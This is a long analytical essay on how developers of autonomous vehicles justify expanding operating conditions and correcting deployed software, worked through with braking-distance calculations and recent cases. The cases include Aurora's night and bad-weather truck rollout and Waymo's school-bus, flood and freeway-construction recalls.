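The car passes both tests if a team tries the higher speed only on a dry road and the wet road only at the old speed. At the higher speed on the wet road, it hits the obstacle at about 12.6 m/s.

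The higher speed alone uses 15 m of the 16.4 m of spare distance, and the wet road alone uses 12 m. Together they would exceed it even if their effects simply added up to 27 m. The actual combined increase is 36 m because braking distance is v²/(2a), so extra speed adds more distance on a wet road, where the deceleration a is lower, than on a dry one. When the effect of one condition depends on another, the two have an *interaction*.

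The last column of the table shows why the two passes need caution. The car passes at 20 m/s only with a detector that never misses. It covers 2 m between pictures and has only 1.4 m to spare, so a single missed picture at the start leads to a collision. If the detector misses one picture in ten, independently of the others, the collision rate at an obstacle rises from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. On a wet road at the old speed, the rate is 1 in 1,000 if rain does not make the detector worse.

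Suppose engineers improve the detector enough to make either change acceptable on its own, but not both together. The new ODD should then allow 20 m/s on dry roads and 15 m/s on wet ones. A list in which every statement limits one attribute, like Shakeri's motorway example, can't express this, because "speed at most 20 m/s" and "road dry or wet" also allow 20 m/s on a wet road. The developer needs a conditional statement, "if the road is wet, the speed is at most 15 m/s", and the car has to recognise a wet road to obey it. Recognising wet roads is more critical after the expansion, because a car that overlooks one may now arrive at 20 m/s, whereas before it arrived at 15 m/s and could still stop.

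### Tracing what the new conditions affect

Before testing, engineers describe exactly how the new conditions differ from the old ones. They then carry out a change-impact analysis, as after a repair, but start from the environment instead of a changed component. *ODD Change Management*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, describes a method meant for three kinds of change. A company may start with a small ODD and enlarge it, take a system from Japan to Europe, or move a warehouse vehicle onto public roads, where different safety rules apply.

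Engineers using the method build a model of the environment and link its elements to the hazard analyses and safety requirements that depend on them. When an element changes, a program follows the links and reports what needs attention. For the braking car on wet roads, the result might be:

| Item in the safety case | Connection with the road surface | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Deceleration of at least 7 m/s² | Tyres grip less on a wet road | Measure it again |
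| Proof that the car stops | Uses the deceleration | Redo it with 4 m/s² |
| Delay of at most 0.5 s | None | Keep the old measurements |
| Miss rate of the detector | Wet roads reflect light, and other cars throw up spray | Measure it again |
| Recognition of the ODD's limits | The speed limit now depends on the surface | Show that the car recognises a wet road in time |

The program can follow only the links that engineers have recorded. If they linked the road surface to the brakes but forgot reflections, the program would list the miss rate among the items that need no new work. Fraunhofer IESE has tried its approach in projects with car and machinery companies but gives no figures for the work saved or the links overlooked.

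The method compares very different environments by grouping their elements under shared concepts. "Humans at Risk", for example, could cover both warehouse workers and pedestrians. This helps engineers find warehouse requirements that also matter on the road. The evidence that a vehicle meets those requirements may not transfer as easily, since tests with adults in reflective vests are a poor guide to how the vehicle will react to a child in a dark coat.

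### Enlarging the tests before the permission

Developers of autonomous vehicles usually expand the test plan and the safety case before they let the vehicles operate in new conditions. They run the added tests, mostly in simulation, and begin operation only once they are satisfied with the results. Otherwise, a braking problem in those conditions might first appear with passengers on board.

Because conditions interact, the new plan needs tests that change several at once. The braking car's developer can use the stopping formula to work out which combination to worry about, but no such formula exists for a detector. The specification may also need additions. On a wet road, for example, a car could meet the requirement "stops in time" and still skid into the next lane.

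Engineers need to compare simulated results for wet roads with track tests on wet roads, because a simulator checked only in dry weather may model tire grip incorrectly or leave out reflections from the road surface. After that, the developer can widen the operating conditions in stages. The car might first drive in light rain at 10 m/s with a person ready to take over, later without that person, and only then at 15 m/s.

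Widening the operating conditions in stages limits the damage from a mistake. If the true collision rate in rain is 1 in 1,000 encounters, a first stage of 200 encounters produces 0.2 collisions on average, while starting with 20,000 encounters produces 20. But the small stage also has an 82% chance of passing without a collision, so a clean result does not prove that the system is safe in rain.

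### Borrowing evidence from the old conditions

New evidence is expensive to collect, and the old record seems too valuable to throw away. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues criticise the common practice of either counting that record in full or discarding it. They instead extend the conservative method of Zhao and colleagues to two sets of conditions.

In their example, a car has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. Let X_A be the probability of failure per scenario in winter and X_B the probability in summer. The assessor wants to know how confident to be that X_B is at most 1 in 1,000, and starts with three statements:

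- Pr(X_A ≤ 1/10,000) = 80%
- Pr(X_B ≤ 1/10,000) = 80%
- Pr(X_B ≤ X_A) = 90%

The last statement, the "no worse than the existing system" assumption, is the only link between the seasons. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues motivate the 90% by supposing that 14% of winter scenarios are adverse, compared with 9% of summer ones. That comparison supports the direction of the claim, but the 90% figure is still a judgement.

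The car then completes n_A winter scenarios and n_B summer scenarios without a failure. Each possible pair of failure probabilities gains or loses credibility according to how well it predicted this, which is measured by

(1 − x_A)^n_A × (1 − x_B)^n_B

The method calculates the lowest confidence about the summer that any opinion fitting the three statements would give. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report that 200 summer scenarios give a confidence of 84.4% without winter evidence and about 89.9% after 1,000 winter scenarios. They conclude that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, but that the benefit levels off as winter evidence accumulates.

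Regulators already accept arguments of this kind. American rules for medical devices refer to "substantial equivalence", and transport safety has the principle "globally at least equivalent". Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that such rules do not specify how much a belief in equivalence should count once there is new evidence.

### An unfavourable opinion, worked through

It helps to look at one opinion that fits the three statements. It divides the assessor's belief among four possibilities:

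| Failure probability in winter | Failure probability in summer | Belief at the start | Belief × chance of the observed successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 70% | 0.621 |
| Zero | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 0.082 |
| Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 0.030 |
| Certain failure | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0 |

The first and second rows give a total probability of 80% to a low failure rate in winter, and the first and last give 80% to a low rate in summer. Summer is worse than winter only in the second row, which has a probability of 10%, the maximum doubt allowed. The last column assumes 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios without a failure. Its numbers add up to 0.733, of which 0.621 comes from cases where summer is safe enough, so the confidence that summer is safe enough is 0.621/0.733, or 84.7%.

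A guaranteed minimum can't be higher than the result for any opinion that the method has to consider. The three statements, as printed, therefore support neither the reported 89.9% nor the 84.4% for the case without winter evidence, where the formula from Zhao and colleagues gives 82.7%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues omit the proof of their theorem for brevity, so the calculation may depend on a condition they did not state. The reported exchange rate, in which 1,000 winter scenarios replace 120 summer ones, is consistent with the printed constraints. Raising the confidence from 82.7% to 84.7% with summer evidence alone would take about 160 more scenarios, so under those constraints 1,000 winter scenarios replace at most about 160 summer ones.

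More winter evidence can even lower the figure. After 10,000 winter scenarios without a failure, the same opinion gives only 75.5%, less than with no winter evidence. A long run of successes makes a flawless winter more credible, and in this opinion a flawless winter goes together with a dangerous summer. Most assessors would find that combination absurd, but it stays in the calculation until they rule it out with another constraint, which they must also defend.

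### When the new conditions are harder

The example moves from harder conditions to easier ones. Developers more often want to go the other way, such as from day to night or from dry roads to wet, and then nobody can claim with 90% confidence that the new conditions are no worse. The figures show what happens as confidence in that kind of opinion falls. They all assume 200 scenarios in the new conditions, and all but the last also assume 1,000 in the old.

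| Confidence that the new conditions are no worse | Most that the method could guarantee |
|---|---|
| 100% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 84.7% |
| 80% | 76.5% |
| Old evidence ignored | 82.7% |

Below about 87%, the assessor gets a better guarantee by ignoring the old evidence. The published example uses 90%, which is only slightly above this threshold.

An assessor could make a weaker assumption, for instance that the new conditions are at most ten times as dangerous as the old ones. By the rule of 3/n, 3,000 dry encounters without a failure support a failure rate below 0.1%. Under the assumption, the rate on wet roads would then be below 1%, which 300 wet encounters without a failure would have shown directly. But the factor of ten needs its own justification. For the braking car at 15 m/s, going from a dry road to a wet one multiplies the calculated collision rate by 100 million, because the car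 can miss only two pictures, instead of ten, and still avoid a collision.

Developers can also restrict the new conditions until the "no worse" assumption becomes plausible. At 11.8 m/s on a wet road, the braking car stops in 23.3 m, slightly less than it needs at 15 m/s on a dry one. It also travels a shorter distance between pictures, so it can still stop in time after more missed detections. Whether the assumption holds then depends mainly on the detector, which engineers can test on recordings made in the rain.

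If neither approach works, the evidence has to come from the added situations. A fleet that meets 5% of its obstacles on wet roads needs 60,000 encounters to collect 3,000 wet ones, however good its record on dry roads.

### When the system changes too

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues hold the car fixed and leave simultaneous changes to the car and its conditions for future work. Their assumption also appears in research on the opposite case, where a new system replaces an old one under the same conditions. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) studied a replacement that engineers think is better than its predecessor. Engineers have long used the record of older mechanical systems to judge new ones, but Littlewood and colleagues note that this is harder with software. A thicker bolt is generally stronger than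 a thin one, but a program with a hundred fewer bugs than its predecessor may contain one new bug that matters more than all those removed.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes research from 2020 that treats a replaced system and a system in a new environment as two versions of one problem. A simple bound shows what they have in common. If an assessor is 95% confident that the old system's failure rate is below some limit, and 90% confident that the new system is no worse, then the confidence that the new system also meets the limit is at least

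0.95 + 0.90 − 1 = 85%

before the new system has run at all. Both confidences must already take the old record into account. A perfect record makes the old system harder to match, and so it can weaken the belief that the new one is no worse.

Doubts about the system and the conditions add up in the same way. An assessor may be 90% confident that a software update did no harm and 90% confident that the new conditions are no harder for the updated car. Together, these guarantee only 80% confidence that the updated car in the new conditions is no worse than the old car in the old conditions. In the example above, the old evidence no longer helped at that level. Yet developers often make both changes at once, because they write the new software to cope with the new conditions.

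### Aurora's trucks: daylight, night and rain

Aurora, an American company, runs self-driving trucks for freight customers. It keeps a general framework of safety claims and derives a separate safety case from it for each use and operational design domain (ODD), building on the cases it has already completed. Aurora had said it would not start running trucks without a driver until it had completed the safety case for the route between Dallas and Houston. At the end of October 2024, it put progress on that case at 97%. This figure measures how much of the work was done, not how safe the trucks were, and the remaining 3% may have contained the hardest claims.

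Autonomous Vehicle International reported the launch after Aurora closed the case. Aurora (2026) counts four software releases between then and February 2026, each of which opened new conditions:

| Release | Conditions opened | Date | Driverless trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dallas–Houston by day | April 2025 | 1 |
| 2 | The same route at night | July 2025 | 3 |
| 3 | Fort Worth to El Paso | Later in 2025 | 5 |
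| 4 | Rain, fog and heavy wind, and routes to Phoenix | February 2026 | 10 in December 2025, then fewer |

Dallas Innovates' *Aurora Begins Nighttime Driverless Truck Runs Between Dallas and Houston* confirms that the first service ran only in daylight, with two trips a day. The night runs began on a Sunday, shortly before Aurora (2025) announced them on 30 July. Arizona Technology Council's *Aurora expands driverless trucking service* reports a fleet of five trucks.

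For the launch, Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) gave more detail than the company's later announcements. It describes simulations of fatal truck crashes on the Dallas–Houston route from 2018 to 2022. In 29 cases, Aurora's system could have been driving the vehicle that started the crash, and Aurora concluded that the system would have prevented all of these crashes. Even if those cases were a random sample, 29 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%. Human drivers also caused these crashes, so simulating them can't identify situations that people handle safely but the software doesn't.

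### The evidence for night driving

Aurora explained its evidence for night driving in *The road never sleeps* (2025), published on 7 August, after the service had begun. Its trucks had driven 700,000 commercial miles at night with a person on board since the start of 2023. Aurora had also rerun simulations of crashes on the route, varying details such as the time of day, distance and speed.

This is the right kind of evidence because it comes from the new conditions, though it is hard to turn into a failure rate. If none of those miles would have ended in a crash without the person on board, the rule of 3/n would support a rate below about 4 crashes per million miles. But Aurora does not report how often the person had to intervene, and it kept changing the software during those two and a half years, so the miles were not all driven by the same version of the system.

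Darkness is also a fairly mild change for these trucks. Their lidar doesn't need daylight because it measures distance with its own laser light, and Aurora claims that it detects objects in the dark more than 450 m away. Darkness affects the cameras most. Rain and fog are harder because, as Aurora acknowledges, they impair both cameras and lidar, though they affect radar less. Rain also makes the road slippery. In fog at night, the cameras lack light and the lidar loses range, so trucks that do well in tests on clear nights and in daytime fog could still fail in fog at night.

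### The evidence for bad weather

At launch, the permitted conditions included sustained winds of up to 25 mph and gusts of up to 35 mph. The company planned to add bad weather to these conditions during 2025. Its test trucks already drove in rain at the time of the night launch, according to Tomorrow's World Today, but it had not finished validating its driverless trucks for rain, and they pulled off the road when the weather became bad. Chris Urmson, the chief executive, expected the driverless trucks to drive in rain by the end of the year.

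Aurora announced the change on 11 February 2026. Bad weather had restricted its driverless operations in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025, so the company had a strong commercial reason to hurry. It still missed its own target date, which is weak evidence that the target did not determine when it made the change.

The company published less about this step than about the expansion to night driving. In its announcement, it reported "over four million tests" before the release, but not how many involved fog or heavy rain, how many combined bad weather with darkness, or how many the trucks failed. It also did not state the new wind limit or how much rain the trucks may drive in, whereas the old limits were precise enough for an outsider to check against a weather report.

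The company also cites 250,000 driverless miles by January 2026 without a collision that it attributes to its system. By the rule of 3/n, this supports a rate below 12 such collisions per million miles under the conditions at the time. Since the trucks were not cleared for bad weather, the record has little or no evidence about rain and fog. It also can't support a "no worse" argument, because the new conditions are harder and the software was new.

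The release also expanded the route network. Aurora lists Dallas–Laredo among the routes of its tripled driverless network, but its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026), dated the same day, describes supervised trips on that route, with driverless validation still to come. Jacobs reports in *Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route* that many "driverless" trucks still carried an observer because manufacturers such as Paccar required one.

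In its safety report, Aurora classed icy roads as known to be unsafe for its system and avoided them by keeping its trucks off the road. The February announcement does not add ice to the conditions in which the trucks can drive. They can now drive in rain but not in freezing rain, and this limit is harder to recognise than the old one between dry and wet weather.

### Outside checks on the expansion

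Edge Case, a safety company, announced in June 2026 that it had spent three months auditing Aurora's safety case. It examined the structure of the whole case and found that evidence supported a sample of claims that it had chosen itself. Aurora hired Edge Case in the first quarter of 2026, so the audit must have ended after the weather release in February. Edge Case does not disclose whether its sample included the claims about rain and fog. Urmson sits on Edge Case's board, but the company says he does not select projects or influence reports.

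A later dispute was about stopped trucks. American rules require a driver to place warning triangles around a truck stopped on the shoulder, which a driverless truck can't do. According to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*, the federal trucking regulator granted an exemption in 2026 that allows warning lights on the cab instead. Aurora made another "no worse" argument, that the lights would probably be at least as safe as triangles. The Truck Safety Coalition, which opposed the exemption, complained of a "scarcity of information". The comparison needs separate evidence for fog, where a triangle some way behind the truck can warn a driver who can't yet see the lights.

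By October 2026, Aurora had reported more than 500,000 driverless miles. Financial Express' *Driverless 18-wheelers are hitting US roads* attributes the figure to the company, and it is not broken down by weather. If a tenth of those miles were driven in rain or fog without a collision, they would support a rate below 60 collisions per million miles in such weather. That limit is ten times the one that 500,000 collision-free miles would support.

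## Correcting a system already in service

Aurora could choose when to let its trucks operate in new conditions. A developer has less choice after a failure in service, because thousands of cars on the road may be running the same software, and any of them could repeat the mistake in the same situation. The developer has to detect the problem, protect the public while engineers look for the cause, and then show that the corrected system can remain in service.

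### How a failure comes to light

A runtime monitor in the car can give the earliest warning. One kind compares current conditions with limits engineers set in advance. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, design such a monitor for automated valet parking. They start from a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and trace it back to conditions a car can measure, including rain, light and speed. Fog, for example, has five grades, the densest with visibility below 60 m. A Bayesian network, which links conditions by probabilities, combines the current measurements with what is known about the detector and its training data. It estimates how likely the detector is to work correctly and how uncertain that estimate is.

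Monitors are software, so engineers have to check them too. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also let a program learn tighter limits from simulated runs. If "fog" in the learned rules means visibility in metres, as it does in their list of limits, then the rules allow the car to operate at high speed in heavy rain only when visibility is worse than about 2,600 m. An expert would notice this at once, but it might go unnoticed if the limits were updated automatically.

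A car can be inside its ODD and still meet something its detector never learned to recognize. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use traffic signs as an example. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it but may appear in only a few training images. *Out-of-distribution detection*, which looks for input unlike the training data, could flag both. It may be worse at flagging a sign that the network failed to learn despite many training images, because the input resembles the training data.

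When a condition is rare, false alarms can outnumber correct ones, as with the truck's snow detection. Slowing down at each alarm would only annoy passengers, but stopping in the lane would create a new danger.

Some failures are invisible from inside the car because the software classifies its own behaviour as correct. A developer can find these by comparing event rates across the fleet. Suppose a fleet normally passes one stopped school bus a week and an update raises this to four. At the old rate, four or more would occur in a week about 2% of the time, and eight or more in two weeks about 0.1% of the time, so the developer could notice the change within a fortnight. A doubled death rate would take far longer to notice because deaths are much rarer.

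Police officers, schools and journalists also report failures. Media reports led NHTSA to open its investigation of Waymo's behaviour around school buses on 17 October 2025 (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). In December, NHTSA sent the company a formal list of questions to learn how widespread the problem was (NHTSA, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025).

### What happens first

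The safest response is often to stop the whole fleet. Aviation authorities grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, after its second crash, and the US Federal Aviation Administration did not let it fly again until November 2020. Stopping is expensive, so developers often restrict the operational design domain (ODD) instead and keep the system running where they still trust it.

A developer needs to check a change even if it only restricts the ODD. A proof that covers every situation in the original ODD also covers the smaller one, but a failure rate may not carry over, because the restriction changes how often the remaining situations occur. In an invented example, a robotaxi has 0.5 crashes per million miles on freeways and 2 on city streets. If it may no longer use a 10-mile freeway route and takes 12 miles of streets instead, a million such trips produce 24 crashes instead of 5.

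Another option is to hand control to a simpler controller. In a *simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha helped to develop, a complex controller drives only while a simple, verified one could still take over safely. Suppose the simple controller only applies full braking, and a switch checks the gap to an obstacle ahead ten times a second. At 15 m/s on a dry road, the car needs 23.6 m to stop and covers 1.5 m before the next check, so the switch must hand over once the gap falls below 25.1 m. On a wet road the threshold is 37.1 m, so a switch set for dry roads would act too late.

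This arrangement makes later corrections easier because the proof covers the switch and the brakes whatever the planner does, so engineers can replace the planner without redoing the proof. But the switch still needs a measurement of the gap, so the fallback will not brake for a van that the sensors have not detected.

Hodge and colleagues recommend deciding on such responses before deployment. Their *update strategy* specifies what the system does immediately after an alert, and how engineers assess its impact and then fix the problem.

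### The argument for using the original tools

Once the immediate danger has passed, the developer has to justify returning to normal service. The case for using the same tools as before approval has five premises:

1. An approval covers one version of the system in one ODD.
2. A correction changes the version, the ODD or both.
3. The change may have effects beyond the failure that prompted it.
4. Every affected claim in the safety case needs evidence as strong as the original approval required.
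5. Producing that evidence takes the simulator, tests, checkers and proofs that produced it the first time, kept up to date.

If all five are true, a developer who can no longer run those tools cannot properly correct the system.

The braking car may now drive at up to 15 m/s on wet roads as well as dry ones. It often brakes for plastic bags and shadows, so engineers write a patch that makes the software track a suspected obstacle for another half second before braking. This works, but it doubles the delay from 0.5 to 1 s.

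| | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance on a dry road | 23.6 m | 31.1 m |
| Successive missed pictures that cause a collision on a dry road | 11 | 6 |
| Collision rate at an obstacle on a dry road, if the detector misses one picture in ten | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in a million |
| Stopping distance on a wet road | 35.6 m | 43.1 m |
| Obstacle detected at 40 m on a wet road | Stops 4.4 m short | Hits it at 5 m/s |

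A team that tested the patch only for false alarms would call it a success. If the team also repeated the dry-road test, the car would still stop in time, although the collision rate on dry roads had risen 100,000-fold. The team would need a wet-road test or calculation to discover that the patched car hits an obstacle it would previously have stopped for.

The engineers don't have to rerun everything to find this out. The patch doesn't change the brakes or the detector, so the old measurements of deceleration and miss rates remain valid. The engineers need to recalculate the stopping distances and collision rates and repeat the whole-car tests in which the delay matters. They choose those tests using the change-impact analysis described for repairs. The argument therefore requires the developer to keep all the tools usable, even though each correction needs only some of them. For example,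 a company that scrapped its wet-road simulator after approval would have to rebuild it before it could check the effect of a half-second delay.

### Small changes and the school buses

The size of a change is a poor guide to its effects. Doubling the delay might mean editing a single number, and one of Waymo's updates had consequences in an existing part of the software. Many small changes do not need this much attention, however. New colours on the passengers' screen, for example, do not require a braking test.

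In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA and remedy it. This is called a *recall*, even if the remedy is delivered wirelessly. Waymo describes the school-bus defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had long included features to keep robotaxis from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how it predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a robotaxi waiting for a school bus was in the way, and the robotaxi drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop sign was still extended.

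Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. Waymo's field monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, and engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October a company committee decided to send out a correction ahead of the normal schedule. After validating it, Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 police citations and no collisions connected with the defect.

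The case supports the third premise, that a change can have distant effects, but it doesn't show that the original tests would have caught this effect. They would have had to include a school bus that stood still long enough, in a position where the new prediction method treated the robotaxi as an obstruction.

Violations continued after the correction. Austin's school district counted 19, five of them after a 5 November letter from Waymo describing its software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Those five are weak evidence against the update, because some cars did not receive it until 17 November 2025. More seriously, NHTSA later found that most of the incidents reported during its earlier investigation had happened after that date. On 6 November 2026 it therefore opened a *recall query*, an investigation of whether a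 remedy works.

Even so, the update may have helped. About nine weeks passed between the wide release of the faulty software and the remedy date, and about 50 weeks between the remedy date and the query. If the cars met the same number of school buses each week, an update that prevented 80% of violations would still leave about ten weeks' worth at the old rate, slightly more than the nine weeks' worth before the remedy. The fleet also grew, which would have increased encounters with school buses, though school holidays would have reduced them. To judge the update, NHTSA needs the number of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus, before and after the update.

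Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. There may have been more violations than citations, because someone has to see a violation and report it before a citation is issued. The later incidents may also have a different cause from the one Waymo corrected, which NHTSA's query is meant to determine. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, is conducting its own investigation.

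### Fixes that cannot wait

The fourth premise, about the strength of the evidence, seems too demanding in an emergency. Suppose a fault causes one dangerous event a day across a fleet, and testing a patch takes ten days. Ten events will happen during testing. Releasing the patch immediately avoids them, but there is a 5% chance that it contains a new fault, which would cause 20 events a day for ten days before anyone corrects it. That is also ten events on average. If the chance of a new fault were slightly lower, releasing the untested patch would be the better choice.

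A developer can often avoid this choice by keeping the cars away from the dangerous conditions until the patch is ready. Waymo did this after one of its robotaxis, with nobody on board, drove into floodwater on 20 April 2026. According to the company's description in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, but slowed down instead of stopping. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* reports that the incident happened during severe weather in San Antonio.

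On the same day, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could operate, using weather controls and map changes. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles with the fifth and sixth generations of its driving system. Because the restriction depends on weather and location, it works even if the cars do not recognise a flood. However, it excludes only times and places where flooding is likely, so cars could still encounter a fast road flooded by a burst water main on a dry day.

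Waymo described the restriction as an interim remedy and said it was developing a final one. On 11 May, NHTSA told the company in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) to describe the final remedy in an amended report. Waymo does not appear to have filed one by the beginning of December 2026. A restriction can remain in place for months after the emergency that justified it, and a company is more tempted to leave it there if it loses little business as a result.

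After the school-bus violations, Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when children travel to and from school. Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked the company whether it had done so or planned to. Waymo's recall report lists the software update but no such pause. A pause would have protected children during the weeks when engineers were finding the cause, writing the correction and installing it.

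An emergency may justify weaker evidence for a short time, but the developer still has to run the missing tests afterwards. If each update has a 5% chance of introducing a serious fault that nobody notices, ten updates have about a 40% chance of introducing at least one. If a developer treats every correction as an emergency, the original safety case will eventually no longer describe the system.

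### Updates approved in advance

Regulators have tried to avoid a full approval for every update. *UN Regulation No. 156*, in force since January 2021, sets rules for software updates in countries that apply it under the 1958 agreement. The manufacturer needs a software update management system, which an authority assesses and certifies for up to three years. For each update, the manufacturer records the software versions, identifies the vehicles concerned and checks that their configuration is compatible. It also works out which other systems depend on the updated one and whether the update affects anything relevant to the vehicle's approval.

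If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer must apply for an extension or a new approval. Otherwise, the manufacturer documents its assessment and can proceed. The regulation also covers installation. If an update fails, for example, the car must be able to return to the previous version or reach a safe state.

These rules are largely consistent with the first three premises, since they tie approval to identified software and require the manufacturer to trace the effects of a change. Their weak point is that the manufacturer makes the first assessment. A company that saw the braking patch as a comfort improvement, because it prevents needless stops, might never consider its effect on wet roads.

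The United States does not belong to the 1958 agreement, and NHTSA did not have to approve the new software for Waymo's school-bus correction before the company installed it. Waymo had installed the correction on every affected car before it filed the recall. A year later, NHTSA was investigating whether the remedy had worked.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers get some changes approved in advance. A manufacturer may submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its device, describing the intended changes, how they will be developed and tested, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. A company could use such a plan to retrain software that reads medical images, provided each new version passes the agreed tests.

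Under the plan, every correction still needs evidence to the original standard, but it does not need a new decision by the authority. The manufacturer has to produce that evidence with methods it fixed before it knew the results.

The braking car could have a plan of this kind. On a wet road at 15 m/s, it needs 28.1 m for braking itself. With detection at 40 m, that leaves 11.9 m for the delay, so the car stops in time with any delay up to 0.79 s. An authority could approve all updates that keep the delay below, say, 0.6 s and leave the brakes, the speed limit and the detector unchanged. Engineers would only have to measure the delay. The patch with a delay of 1 s would fall outside the plan, and the developer would have to submit new evidence or lower the speed limit on wet roads. At 14 m/s, the patched car needs 38.5 m to stop, which is within the 40 m detection distance.

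Advance approval works best for changes that people can foresee and measure. Most corrections follow failures that nobody foresaw, so they are less likely to fit a plan approved in advance.

### A road record made of many versions

Waymo's record may be a reason not to require separate approval for each software version. Its cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles with far fewer injuries than human drivers would have caused, and the company changed their software many times during that period.

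A safety record that combines several software versions can easily hide a bad one. In July 2025 Waymo's fleet drove about 2 million miles a week, according to School Transportation News' *NHTSA investigates autonomous Waymo rides after illegal school bus passing*. At that pace, the faulty school-bus software covered about 18 million miles in its nine weeks of wide use. Suppose those miles were part of a 170-million-mile record, and the other versions injured people 82% less often than human drivers. If the faulty version had caused injuries at three times the rate of the others, the combined record would still have shown a 78% reduction. Eighteen million miles are also far too few to judge one version's rate of fatal crashes, which Kalra and Paddock calculated would take 275 million.

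Injury figures also leave out dangerous behaviour that hurts no one. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced the school-bus recall, its chief safety officer cited 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than with human drivers. The violations had caused no collisions, so they did not affect that figure. Waymo's Safety Board had considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally and still decided on a recall.

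Regulators can also draw the wrong conclusion from miles combined across software releases. After the first reported school-bus incident, NHTSA judged that earlier ones were likely, partly because Waymo's fleet had already driven 100 million miles. But the fleet had driven nearly all those miles before it received the faulty release, so they show little about how often the defect had caused such incidents. NHTSA may still have been right, since Waymo's mention of "increased" rates implies that its cars had occasionally passed stopped buses for other reasons.

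The software versions in the record had other known defects. Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles with software older than the release of 7 November 2024 after minor collisions with obstacles in the road (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, 2025).

Waymo's record is still some reason to expect a low injury rate from its next software version, because the company's process for developing, testing and releasing software appears to have produced versions with low injury rates on average so far. This reasoning holds only if Waymo keeps using that process, including its tests, so the record can't justify skipping them.

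### When the tools missed the failure

The last objection is that the tests themselves may be inadequate. A system that passed every test before approval and then failed on the road may pass the same tests after a faulty correction, because they still omit the conditions in which it failed. The simulator never exposed the braking car to fog, so any repair to the car's behaviour in fog would pass.

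Engineers have to extend their verification tools before using them to check a correction. They may need to add a missing scenario, a stricter specification or a better model of the brakes. The extended simulator should first reproduce the failure with the old software, since otherwise a pass by the new software doesn't show that the correction worked. The old tests remain useful for checking behaviour that the correction was not meant to change.

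The fifth premise also seems to rule out better tools. Nothing in the argument justifies that, and a new simulator or verifier can produce equally good evidence. But if the old version fails in 3% of runs in one simulator and the new version fails in 2% of runs in another, engineers cannot tell whether the car improved or the second simulator is easier. They have to run both versions in the same simulator. "The same tools" is best understood as tools that can examine both versions in the same way and can still check the original claims.

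Waymo's freeway recall is an example of correcting a system in response to individual failures. The company began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six robotaxis in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones on 11 and 19 April 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced operational measures to improve how its cars identified closures and responded to them.

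On 18 May seven more robotaxis entered lanes under construction, this time in the San Francisco Bay Area. They drove between the cones that marked the closure because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. It began to resume freeway service on 25 June, and all the recalled vehicles had new software by 29 June. The update was meant to make the cars better at recognising construction zones, give the zones more weight in driving decisions and slow the cars down near them. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one.

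The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so the defect was not a recent side effect like the one around school buses. Repeating old tests would probably not have revealed it. The cars needed tests with many kinds of closure, including ones with misplaced cones, missing signs, or a hazard in the next lane that could make the planner steer towards the gap.

Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that in the autumn three Waymos entered an active construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Highway 280. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) concluded that the incursions had recurred despite Waymo's corrective actions. On 11 November it changed the company's permit to ban freeway driving, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California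 Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then suspended freeway service in its other markets too.

None of the construction-zone incidents behind the ban caused an injury or collision. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) also reports that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, according to the newspaper's analysis. Crashes can become rarer on ordinary roads while the cars still mishandle a particular kind of closure.

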